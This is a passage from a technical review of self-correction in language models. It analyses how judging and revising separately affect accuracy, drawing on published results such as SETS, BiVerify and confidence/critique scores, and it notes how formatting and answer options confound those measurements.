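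The reported averages imply that only about a third of the first solutions were right, so there were more errors to fix than correct answers to lose. About 93% of the error reports concerned solutions that were wrong. Even if every false alarm had turned a correct solution into a wrong one, Hegde's threshold would have been only 67%. Luo and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.98 between an agent's repair rate and its final accuracy. This doesn't show that repair is the more important step, because agents that are good at repairing errors may also solve more tasks on the first attempt.

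### Confidence and critique scores

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, use other names for the same two overall rates. Their Confidence Level is the chance that a right answer stays right (1 − *g*), and their Critique Score is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right (*c*). Final accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the shares of right and wrong first answers. The table gives their GSM8K results for two models, in percentages.

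| Model | Accuracy before → after | Confidence Level | Critique Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 → 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy even though it kept more of its right answers than Llama did. Because it started at 93.6%, it would have needed a Critique Score of about 47% to break even. With the same two scores but a starting accuracy of 71%, it would gain 4.7 points. Llama would lose 4.9 points if it started at 93.6%. The starting accuracy therefore determines whether either model gains or loses.

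To compare models with different starting accuracies, Yang and colleagues propose a Relative Self-Correction Score. For a model with starting accuracy *p*, it places the final accuracy on a scale from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². The upper end is the accuracy the model would reach if it kept every right answer and fixed wrong ones at rate *p*. Llama scores about 0.67 and GPT-4 Turbo about 0.38. But the score is above 0.5 exactly when accuracy has risen, so a model with fixed correction and corruption rates can score above 0.5 from one starting accuracy and below it from another.

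Changing the prompt tended to raise one of the two scores and lower the other. The standard prompt asked Llama the question again, a second encouraged confidence in the first answer, and a third encouraged criticism of it. The last column below comes from applying the identity to the GSM8K scores, with a starting accuracy of 71.0%.

| Prompt | Confidence Level | Critique Score | Final accuracy on GSM8K |
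|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 91.7% | 44.9% | 78.1% |
| Encourage confidence | 93.5% | 32.9% | 75.9% |
| Encourage criticism | 77.7% | 47.9% | 69.1% |

Encouraging Llama to be critical helped it fix slightly more errors but also made it change far more right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy would fall below its starting level. A judge with a stricter threshold for accepting answers would produce the same kind of trade-off, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that explanation.

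The Critique Score and the Confidence Level each depend on both judging and revising, although their names suggest that they measure the two steps separately. In a loop that revises only rejected answers, the Critique Score is *s*·*r*, where *s* is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and *r* is the share of those that revision corrects. A score of 24% could mean that the judge catches 60% of errors and revision corrects 40% of those, or that the judge catches 30% and revision corrects 80%. The Confidence Level is 1 − *f*·*d*, where *f* is the share of right answers the judge rejects and *d* is the share of those that revision changes. It can be high because the judge rarely rejects right answers or because revision rarely changes the ones that are rejected.

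The experiments do not separate judging from revising, because asking the question again produces a second answer but no verdict on the first. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. When both answers are wrong, their method cannot show whether the model kept its mistake or the question was too hard.

### Where repeated rounds lead

If the two rates stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards a fixed limit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive this by applying the identity over and over. After *t* rounds,

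accuracy = *L* + (1 − *c* − *g*)ᵗ·(*p* − *L*), where *L* = *c* / (*c* + *g*)

The limit *L* does not depend on the starting accuracy *p*. If a model starts at *L*, a single round fixes as many answers as it spoils, so accuracy stays the same. In the worked example, *c* is 0.24 and *g* is 0.05, so *L* is 82.8%. Over repeated rounds at those rates, a model that starts at 80% would slowly improve toward 82.8%, and one that starts at 95% would fall toward it.

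The GSM8K scores give limits of 84.4% for Llama3-8B and 88.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo starts 22.6 points ahead, but its lead would eventually shrink to 3.8 points, mostly because Llama improves. Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound. This is accurate for Llama but not for GPT-4 Turbo, because GPT-4 Turbo starts above its limit.

One study measured the rates in one round and, assuming they stayed constant, predicted accuracy over five rounds for eight models and eight datasets. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. The model saw only its latest answer in each round, which makes constant rates more plausible than in loops such as SETS, where the prompt contains every earlier attempt.

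The rates are less likely to stay constant when the problems vary in difficulty. With a perfect verifier, *g* is zero, and the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%. Yang and colleagues report that it did in their tests. But when Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 perfect verdicts for up to 15 rounds, it solved only 38% of the graph colourings. A loop tends to fix the easier problems first, so the correction rate is likely to fall once mostly harder ones remain.

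*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) uses the same two-rate model and break-even condition to decide whether a self-correction loop should continue. In tests on two mathematics datasets and one dataset of yes-or-no questions, only models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones avoided losing accuracy. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed level for o4-mini, and fell for GPT-5.

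That 0.5% boundary depends on the model's initial accuracy. With a correction rate of 10%, the break-even corruption rate is about 0.5% for a model that starts at 95% accuracy, but 3.3% for one that starts at 75%. *BiVerify* changed 4% of right answers to wrong ones and still gained 20 points, because more than half of the first answers were wrong.

Liu and Meng also changed the corruption rate directly by prompting GPT-4o mini to verify its answer first. This cut the rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. One round at a 2% corruption rate can lower accuracy by at most two points, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The gain was small, as the identity predicts when the correction rate is also close to zero.

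### What the totals leave open

Many papers report only the accuracy before and after correction. From these figures, a reader can calculate the difference between the number of wrong answers corrected and the number of right answers made wrong, but not either number. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review and redo its answers to 200 GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. When they used an answer key to stop it from revising right answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

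In the first round without the key, GPT-4's right answers fell from 191 to 183, so Reitich works out that it spoiled eight more answers than it fixed. Since only nine were wrong at the start, it may have fixed anywhere from none (and spoiled eight) to all nine (and spoiled 17). The corruption rate was between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

With the answer key, the number of right answers rose from 191 to 195. The procedure never revised an answer that was already right, so GPT-4 must have fixed exactly four of its nine errors. This raised accuracy by two points, and fixing all nine would have raised it by 4.5.

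Overall accuracy is more informative when the loss is large. In the same study, GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of self-correction. Even if it fixed none of its wrong answers, it must have changed about half of its right answers to wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues attribute such losses to models being unable to judge their own reasoning properly. The results with the answer key show that better verdicts would help, but not how bad the model's own verdicts were, since the procedure never recorded a separate verdict. The size of the loss also depended on the wording of the review prompt. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the model was prompted to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was prompted to verify the answer and explain.

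### Why verdicts need a separate scale

The identity compares the correctness of the system's answer at two moments, so Reitich excludes checks that return only a verdict. In those checks, the first measurement is whether the answer is right, but the second is whether the judge calls it right.

Treating the two as equivalent would count false acceptances as corrections. In the worked example, the judge accepts 80 of the 200 wrong answers, and all 80 would count as corrected. A judge that accepted every answer would appear to fix every error without changing any answers.

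### How the rates shift

Correction and corruption rates depend on the procedure and the set of problems, and Reitich shows how easily they change. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that had already passed their tests, and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained help written by another model, Mistral, Llama broke 100. All the programs worked at the start, so the experiment can't show whether the same help would have fixed broken ones.

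The order of the answers in a prompt can affect accuracy. Qwen 2.5 chose among four answers that Llama 3.2 had written to each of 200 GSM8K problems, with Llama's first answer as the starting point. Shuffling the answers raised the estimated correction rate from 25.5% to 34.9%, but also raised the corruption rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 79.5% to 77.0%, because Qwen often chose whichever answer came first, which was usually correct in the original order.

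How well the two rates predict accuracy also depends on the mix of problems. Reitich measured both rates on arithmetic problems with five levels of nesting, where one model saw another's worked solution before answering, and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. Predictions from average rates for the whole set were off by an average of 0.8 points when the new set had the same mix of levels, and by 7.1 points when it contained only one level. Using separate rates for each level cut the latter error to about 3.8 points, but each rate then had to be estimated from fewer right and wrong answers.

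## Experiments that measure the contribution of each step

Few studies report enough counts to calculate separate rates for judging and revising. Researchers more often use ablation, removing one step from a system and measuring how the final accuracy changes. Chen and colleagues did this with SETS, keeping the prompts for solving, judging and revising the same across versions.

### Voting, verdicts and revision in SETS

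They ran Gemini 1.5 Pro on six tasks. Besides the mathematics and planning sets, these included 150 reasoning puzzles from LiveBench and 442 problems from LiveCodeBench, in which the model predicts the correct output of a function for a given input. Three of the versions add the steps one at a time:

- Majority voting uses 100 solutions.
- Verified voting samples 50 solutions, judges each one and votes among those judged correct. If the judge rejects all 50, they all count.
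- SETS samples 20 solutions, puts each through up to three rounds of judging and revising, and then votes.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the differences in percentage points.

| Task | Majority voting | Verified voting | SETS | Gain from verdicts | Further gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 49.9 | 60.6 | 68.5 | +10.7 | +7.9 |
| Meeting planning | 48.8 | 55.7 | 59.6 | +6.9 | +3.9 |
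| MATH 500 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 89.3 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| AIME | 32.2 | 28.3 | 33.3 | −3.9 | +5.0 |
| LiveBench | 52.2 | 58.7 | 60.7 | +6.5 | +2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 54.3 | 64.9 | 77.8 | +10.6 | +12.9 |

On average, verdicts added 5.3 points and revision another 5.4, but the gains varied widely between tasks. AIME has only 60 problems, so each of its two differences amounts to about two or three problems. The figures are averages of three runs. On trip planning, the standard deviation was 6.2 points for majority voting and 9.7 for verified voting, about as large as the differences. The true variation may be larger, because a single loop without voting had a standard deviation of zero on all six tasks, which would be very unlikely if the three runs were independent.

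The last column compares discarding a rejected solution, as verified voting does, with rewriting it, as SETS does. It doesn't show what revision would achieve without judging, because every version of the system that revises also judges first. The effects of judging and revising multiply, so the gain from each also depends on which one the experimenter adds first.

Extra computation is unlikely to explain the gain from revision, because SETS generated fewer tokens than verified voting on every task except trip planning. On MATH 500, it generated about half as many (25,392 per problem compared with 46,997).

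The prompts may explain part of the LiveCodeBench result. The solving prompt came from the benchmark, and the model's solutions averaged only about 165 tokens. The revising prompt included an instruction to work out the output step by step, which might have improved the model's first answers too. Without LiveCodeBench, the average gains fall to 4.2 points for verdicts and 3.9 for revision.

The planning tasks provide better evidence that revision finds solutions that sampling misses. When Chen and colleagues used the answer key to choose the final solution, SETS clearly beat fresh attempts on both planning tasks and LiveCodeBench while using a similar number of tokens. On LiveCodeBench, SETS won even when the answer key was used only to choose among the fresh attempts. Its advantage was smaller on the other three tasks.

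Voting across loops mattered at least as much as self-verification or self-correction. A single loop with up to five rounds scored 59.5% on trip planning, 54.1% on meeting planning, 87.8% on MATH 500, 23.3% on AIME, 48.0% on LiveBench and 74.9% on LiveCodeBench. SETS, which votes across loops, scored 6.9 points higher on average. But the single loop needs far less compute, and on LiveCodeBench it beat verified voting by ten points with less than a twentieth of the tokens.

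Gemini did much better when it judged each candidate solution separately than when it received 100 in one prompt and had to pick the best. With the second method, it scored 75.9% on MATH 500 and 8.9% on AIME, well below the 83.2% and 23.3% it achieved with a single answer.

### Separate scores for judging and revising

Chen and colleagues also scored the two steps separately for four models on each of the six tasks. They measured how well each model detected errors in its own first answers and how accuracy changed after one or two rounds of correction. The table shows five of the 24 model-task combinations. Precision, recall and first-answer accuracy are in percent, and changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

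| Model and task | Precision | Recall | First-answer accuracy | Change after one round | Change after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, AIME | 89.2 | 71.7 | 23.3 | −5.0 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH 500 | 14.9 | 56.1 | 94.8 | −3.8 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LiveCodeBench | 16.3 | 45.7 | 95.3 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, meeting planning | 78.7 | 80.2 | 53.6 | +0.4 | +2.1 |
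| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (thinking), meeting planning | 79.7 | 83.2 | 50.5 | +10.8 | +14.9 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro judged its own AIME answers well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 79.5%, but one round of revision lowered its accuracy by five percentage points, or three problems. Only rejected answers can change in this loop, and most of the rejected answers were wrong. Revision must therefore have fixed very few of the wrong answers and replaced some of the few correct ones with wrong ones.

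Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite weakness on MATH 500, where about 85% of the answers it rejected were right, and accuracy fell by 3.8 points after one round. On LiveCodeBench, the share of rejected answers that were right was almost as high, but accuracy rose slightly, so the revisions must have preserved or restored most of the right answers.

The two models in the meeting-planning rows judged about equally well and started from similar accuracy, but one gained 0.4 points and the other 10.8. This suggests that they differed in how well they revised. Some of the gap in gains may come from formatting, though, because Flash-Lite sometimes gave its plans in a format the scoring program could not read. A revision that repeated the same plan in the right format would have counted as a correction.

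Across all 24 combinations, higher verification F1 scores tended to go with larger gains after one round (correlation of about 0.49). The correlation is partly arithmetic, because a high error rate raises precision, which is a component of F1, and also leaves more errors to fix.

Sorting failures by cause can also separate the steps. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about materials science, did this for five models without a thinking mode. Self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had first reported a fault that did not exist, so false rejection accounts for most of the damage. Among the wrong answers that stayed wrong, 56.1% came back unchanged, 28.1% became a different wrong answer, and in 9.8% the model had identified the wrong problem. The unchanged answers could reflect either a missed error or a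 failed revision.

### Adding SETS to a thinking model

Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before answering. Chen and colleagues tested whether SETS still helps in this mode, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which can run with thinking on or off. The table shows accuracy in percent with a budget of one million output tokens per problem.

| Task | Thinking off, SETS | Thinking on, majority voting | Thinking on, SETS |
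|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 64.6 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| Meeting planning | 70.5 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| MATH 500 | 94.2 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| AIME | 66.7 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| LiveBench | 82.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 94.1 | 95.5 | 96.2 |

With thinking on, SETS beat majority voting by an average of 3.3 points, though most of that gain came from meeting planning. SETS without thinking did worse on every task than majority voting with thinking. With a budget of only 100,000 tokens, however, SETS without thinking was slightly ahead on both planning tasks.

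These comparisons somewhat favour SETS. For each budget, the team reported the best test result among all the settings it tried. SETS has two settings, the number of samples and the number of rounds, while voting has only one, so SETS had more chances to get a good score by luck. The comparison at this budget also lacked verified voting, so the 3.3-point gain does not separate the effect of judging from that of revising.

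### Checking in two directions

*BiVerify* has a newer ablation that changes how the system judges answers. Its backward check tests the answer against the conditions in the problem. Its forward check splits the solution into a series of claims and looks for the first one that fails. Both can use programs for algebra, counting and equation solving. When an answer passes one check, the system runs the other, and it accepts the answer only when the same version has passed both. When a check fails, the system revises either the answer or the check, since the check may be faulty. It runs at most four checks in total.

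One experiment ran seven model settings from the DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini families on 170 competition problems, which produced 1,190 first answers. It then applied the full system, and versions with only one kind of check, to those same answers.

| Version | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | – | 45.6% |
| Backward check only | 119 | 15 | 54.4% |
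| Forward check only | 210 | 22 | 61.4% |
| Both checks | 261 | 22 | 65.7% |

Adding the backward check to the forward one led to 51 more corrections without increasing the total number of right answers changed to wrong ones. The extra corrections may come from detecting more errors, from more useful critiques, or from both, because a failed check also gives the reviser information about the error. A failed forward check shows where the first faulty claim is, while a failed backward check shows which condition the answer violates.

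The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each step contributed. In 421 cases, the first answer passed both checks, and 81% of those answers were right, or about 341 right and 80 wrong. In every other case, the first answer failed at least one check.

| | Wrong first answers | Right first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 647 | 543 |
| Failed at least one check | about 567 (88%) | about 202 (37%) |
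| Changed by the end | 261 became right | 22 became wrong |

The checks flagged more than a third of the right answers, but only about 11% of those ended up wrong, perhaps partly because the system could revise a faulty check instead of the answer. About one in eight wrong answers passed both checks. Of the wrong answers that failed a check, about 46% ended up right, so more than half remained wrong. Failed repairs therefore accounted for more of this system's uncorrected errors than missed detections did.

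The system found the right answer at some point to 288 of the problems it had first got wrong, but its final answers to 27 of these were wrong.

The contribution of each direction is harder to determine. The backward check produced a net gain of 104 right answers when used alone, and the forward check produced 188. In the full system, the net gain was 199 after backward checks and 40 after forward checks. Every run starts with a backward check, so backward checks have the first chance to catch the easier errors. That order doesn't explain why backward checks gained more in the full system than they did alone.

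### Whether to revise and whether to keep the revision

Before revision, the system decides whether the model should write a new solution. After revision, it must choose between the old solution and the new one. In a SETS loop, the judge makes the first decision, but no step compares the two solutions, so a revision can replace a better solution.

Deciding whether to revise an answer can save computation, because a model that keeps its answer doesn't have to write another. Deciding whether to accept the revision can't save that computation, since the revision is already written, but the decision can be based on information from the revision. In *ESC* (2026), a system for models that work with images and text, a separate verifier model makes both decisions, and the ablations remove them one at a time.

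In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) studied the first decision with 29 open models. The tasks were math word problems (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions about short passages (BoolQ), and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Always revising lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. As an alternative, Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to predict whether a revision would help, using features of the first answer such as its length, format and token probabilities. The table shows accuracy in percent.

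| Model and task | First answer | Always revise | Revise when the gate allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

Comparing gated revision only with the first answer would overstate the gate's contribution for Llama. Always revising fixed 381 of Llama's answers and spoiled 44, a gain of 25.5 points. The gate blocked 20 of the harmful changes but also 12 of the helpful ones, so it added eight right answers, or 0.6 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, revision alone was harmful overall, and adding the gate turned the loss into a gain. For Qwen3-Coder, the gate eliminated the entire 27.6-point gain from revision.

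To decide whether to revise, the gate therefore has to predict both whether the first answer is wrong and whether this model can fix it. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on problems that weren't used to tune it.

The wording of the revision prompt also affected accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Stronger encouragement to switch answers changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

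For the second decision in some GSM8K runs, Zhang required the model to write KEEP or CHANGE and kept the old answer unless the model wrote CHANGE. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision because the rule never replaced an answer. In 432 cases, the rule kept the old answer by default, without an explicit KEEP. Accuracy alone would not show whether the model had approved its answers or failed to follow the instruction.

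Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, tested a protocol called IoE, in which the model reviews its own answer, keeping it if confident and updating it otherwise. If the two answers differ, another prompt asks the model to choose the better one. On GSM8K, the review lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 89.5% to 85.5%, and the final choice brought it back to 88.2%. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the choice did not change accuracy. In the protocol's original test, on GPT-3.5, reported accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.1% after the review and to 78.5% after the choice.

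### When revision only repairs the format

Most experiments use a program to extract the final answer from the model's text. If the program can't find an answer, it scores the response as wrong, even when the reasoning leads to the right result. A revision that states that result clearly then counts as a successful correction. Conversely, a right answer appears to become wrong when the revision runs out of tokens before its final line.

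Chen, Qu and Wang separate these effects by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = change among readable pairs + right answers gained when the text becomes readable − right answers lost when it becomes unreadable

A pair is readable if the program could extract an answer both before and after revision. The team applied this to 29 combinations of task, model and prompt, most of which used Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

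Revision raised Qwen3.5-9B's measured score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by 14.5 points, mostly because the scoring program could not read about 79 of the model's 400 first answers. Revision produced readable, correct answers to about 55 of those questions, which accounts for 13.8 of the 14.5 points. Among pairs where both answers were readable, the gain was 0.7 points.

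This doesn't prove that the model already had the right answer, since it might have first solved the problem properly during revision. To test this, the team kept the text of both responses and added a short request for the final answer, allowing the model to reply only with a valid option letter, so every response had a readable answer. The table compares the apparent gains, in points, before and after this step.

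| Model and task | Original change | Change among readable pairs | Change with forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ARC science questions | −2.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 |

In the eight combinations with the most unreadable answers, forcing an answer removed a median of 71% of the gap between the original change and the change among readable pairs. The two larger models still gained about five points on MMLU. Some of this gain may be real improvement on problems whose first solution stopped too early. Finishing an interrupted solution is useful but better described as extra computation than as correcting a mistake.

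Formatting can reverse an experiment's result. With prompts that often led to cut-off text, revision seemed to lower Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K by 6.8 points. With clearer instructions and more tokens, revision seemed to raise it by 1.0 point. In both cases, accuracy changed little among readable pairs of original and revised answers.

Apart from formatting changes, models with 4 to 12 billion parameters changed fewer than 1% of their readable answers on most short-answer tasks. A clear exception was the trivia set TriviaQA, where Qwen3.5-4B gained 3.0 points among readable pairs. The 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter models changed more answers, usually for the worse. Two much larger models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, showed no net gain among readable pairs, but between 22% and 49% of their first answers were unreadable, so the remaining pairs may not be representative.

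These findings cast doubt on some of the largest gains in other studies. In Zhang's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B started at only 17.4% on GSM8K, although Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0% for a Llama 3 model of the same size. The model's first answers were evidently far worse than it could produce, probably because of the prompt, the token limit or the way the program extracted answers. Much of the rise to 43.0% may therefore just reflect the model recovering from a poor start.

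### How answer options change the score

On multiple-choice questions, revision can raise accuracy even when the reviser only guesses. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. Its judge rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and the reviser replaces each rejected answer with one of the other three options at random. Of the 300 rejected wrong answers, 100 become right. All 50 rejected right answers become wrong, so accuracy rises from 50% to 55%.

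If the same questions had no options and a random guess was never right, accuracy would fall by five points, even though the judge is equally good in both cases. Options also limit the loss of accuracy when a reviser ignores a correct old answer and guesses among all four, since it will pick the right option a quarter of the time.

In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions with and without answer options and had each model review its answers for five rounds. One set of questions asked which person a pronoun refers to, and the other, drawn from the TruthfulQA test, asked about common misconceptions. The table shows the six models' average accuracy with the simplest prompt, calculated from the paper's reported results.

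| Questions and format | First answer | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, free text | 21.3% | 21.7% |
| Pronouns, options | 36.5% | 38.2% |
| Misconceptions, free text | 73.3% | 72.6% |
| Misconceptions, options | 57.5% | 61.9% |

The models changed their answers more often in free text, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and the changes mostly cancelled out. With multiple-choice options, they changed fewer answers but improved slightly more. The starting accuracies are not directly comparable because a program matched the option letters while another language model graded the free text.

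One printed example shows how a model can reach the right option without steadily improving its reasoning. The question asked which church all Mexicans belong to, and the right option, A, was that there is no such church. Llama 3.1 8B first chose B, moved to D in the first review and stayed there for three more rounds. In the fifth, it switched to A and gave a sensible reason. The model might have recognised its mistake, or it might have picked an option it had not tried, since the prompt contained all its earlier answers. A single transcript is not enough to tell which. If the run had stopped one round earlier, the question would have counted as a failure.

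A control that picks at random among the remaining options would measure how much of a gain could come from elimination alone. In the tests with perfect verdicts, some models did no better than this control, even when correctly told that their first answer was wrong.

### How much comes from extra computation

A correction loop also gives the model more tokens to work with. *BiVerify* reports results for some models both with and without thinking, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

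| Model | First answer | After *BiVerify* |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, thinking off | 44.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Flash, thinking on | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, thinking off | 22.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, thinking on (low effort) | 50.6% | 66.5% |

With thinking off, *BiVerify* raised DeepSeek Flash's accuracy by 27.1 points, but the model still scored well below the 88.8% it reached in one attempt with thinking on. Longer reasoning before the first answer could therefore have produced much of this gain. With GPT-5.4 Mini, however, *BiVerify* raised accuracy from 22.9% to 70.6% without thinking, far above the 50.6% the model reached with low-effort thinking alone. A higher thinking effort might have narrowed that gap.

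Computation alone can't explain *BiVerify*'s results. On DeepSeek Flash without thinking, *BiVerify* used about 534,000 tokens per problem after the first answer. ProgCo-Py, a rival method that also checks answers with Python programs, used about twice as many but reached only 52.9%. Tool access can't explain the difference either, since both methods had it. But the study didn't compare *BiVerify* with a majority vote over fresh attempts using a similar number of tokens, so it doesn't show whether checking and revising was the best use of those tokens.

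Chen and colleagues compared SETS with majority voting at equal numbers of output tokens, and SETS was more accurate in most cases. The pattern was the same when they compared the methods by number of model calls or by monetary cost. Voting usually stopped improving after a moderate number of samples, while SETS continued to gain. With a fixed budget, using more of it for rounds of judging and revising and less for new samples generally raised accuracy, although the planning tasks gained little after four rounds. However, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters did worse on MATH 500 with SETS than with majority voting.

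The best method can also change with the token budget. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) compared its own system with ProgCo-Py and with Self-Refine, a simple loop of feedback and revision, starting from the same first answers by DeepSeek Flash. With 40,000 extra tokens per problem, Self-Refine was the most accurate. The new system overtook it at about 61,000 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 65.9% at 90,000 tokens to 74.1% at 700,000.

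## Training a model to judge and training it to revise

Most of the correction loops described so far used prompts alone to make a model judge or revise. Training can improve either skill, but it can also improve the model's first answers, and any of these improvements can raise final accuracy. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to train one skill and then measure judging, revising and first-answer accuracy separately.

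The methods below use two main kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a program gives each one a reward. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

### Training on verdicts alone

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for correct solutions and the other only for correct verdicts on its own solutions. A program checked the second copy's solutions against an answer key, dropped problems with no correct solution, and selected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for the copy to judge.

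The table shows each model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests and the accuracy of its verdicts on solutions by a different model. All figures are percentages.

| Model size | Solving, after solution training | Solving, after verdict training | Verdicts, untrained | Verdicts, after solution training | Verdicts, after verdict training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
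| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to judge solutions could solve problems about as well as models trained to solve them. They also wrote shorter solutions, averaging 1,152 tokens at 7 billion parameters, compared with 4,458 for the model trained to solve. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving but not the reverse. The claim that learning to solve doesn't improve judging fits the two smaller models better than the largest, whose verdicts improved by 4.4 points after training to solve and 5.0 after training to judge.

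Matching solution training was also easy, at least for the smallest model, because solution training barely improved its accuracy. With majority voting on four of the tests, the model averaged 23.1% without training, 23.4% after solution training and 25.1% after verdict training. Including the model's verdicts on its own solutions in the vote raised accuracy by 1.5 points for the verdict-trained version but lowered it slightly for the other two. This is direct evidence that verdict training improved self-verification, although a single AIME problem accounts for more than half of the 1.5 points.

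Training a model to judge answers may also make it better at solving problems, because checking an answer that is only a number often requires solving the problem again. Rewarding correct verdicts then also rewards correct working.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models notice errors in the middle of a solution. They had GPT-4.1 turn Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to 1,545 problems into unfinished solutions containing mistakes, then had each model continue them. The verdict-trained model reached the right answer much more often than the other two, while solution training helped only slightly. Better solving alone doesn't easily explain this, since the two kinds of training had produced similar accuracy on ordinary problems. But the test measures noticing and fixing an error together, and the mistakes GPT-4.1 planted may be easier to notice than a model's own.

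Alternating between verdict and solution training gave the best average accuracy at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (22.7% and 40.3%). At 3 billion parameters, it reached 29.4%, no better than verdict training alone. At every size, rewarding both skills in the same training step was less effective than alternating. These experiments separate judging from solving, but no run trained revision by itself.

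### Learning to check and using the checks

Training a model to judge its own work can raise accuracy by making the model better at solving problems or by giving it better checks to act on. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, separated these effects by switching the checks off after training. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles without words.

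The model writes one step, such as filling in some cells, and then labels it right or wrong. If the label is "wrong", the program discards the step and the model samples a new one from the same position instead of revising the old one. Yu and colleagues also tried teaching the models to turn wrong steps into right ones, but the models found this difficult and gained little from it.

The table gives the percentage of harder problems solved. These are multiplications whose longer number has six to eight digits and Sudoku grids with 36 to 53 blanks.

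| Task and model size | No verdict training | Verdict training, checks off | Verdict training, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 1 million parameters | 2.0 | 52.7 | 44.6 |
| Multiplication, 4 million | 37.3 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| Multiplication, 16 million | 65.9 | 65.2 | 76.7 |
| Sudoku, 4 million | 3.3 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Sudoku, 16 million | 48.8 | 50.1 | 53.1 |

The smaller models gained mostly from learning to judge, even with the checks off, while the largest gained mostly from using the checks. Verdict training also repeated the original solution examples, but this extra practice can't explain the jump from 2.0% to 52.7%. When trained on the same examples with more detailed labels, which mark each part of a step separately, the smallest model solved only 2.2% of the multiplications with the checks off.

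Yu and colleagues also prove when such checks help. Suppose a problem takes *n* steps and each step has a chance *μ* of being right if the earlier ones were. Without checks, accuracy is *μ*ⁿ. With checks and unlimited retries, it is

[*μ*(1 − *e*₋) / (*μ*(1 − *e*₋) + (1 − *μ*)*e*₊)]ⁿ

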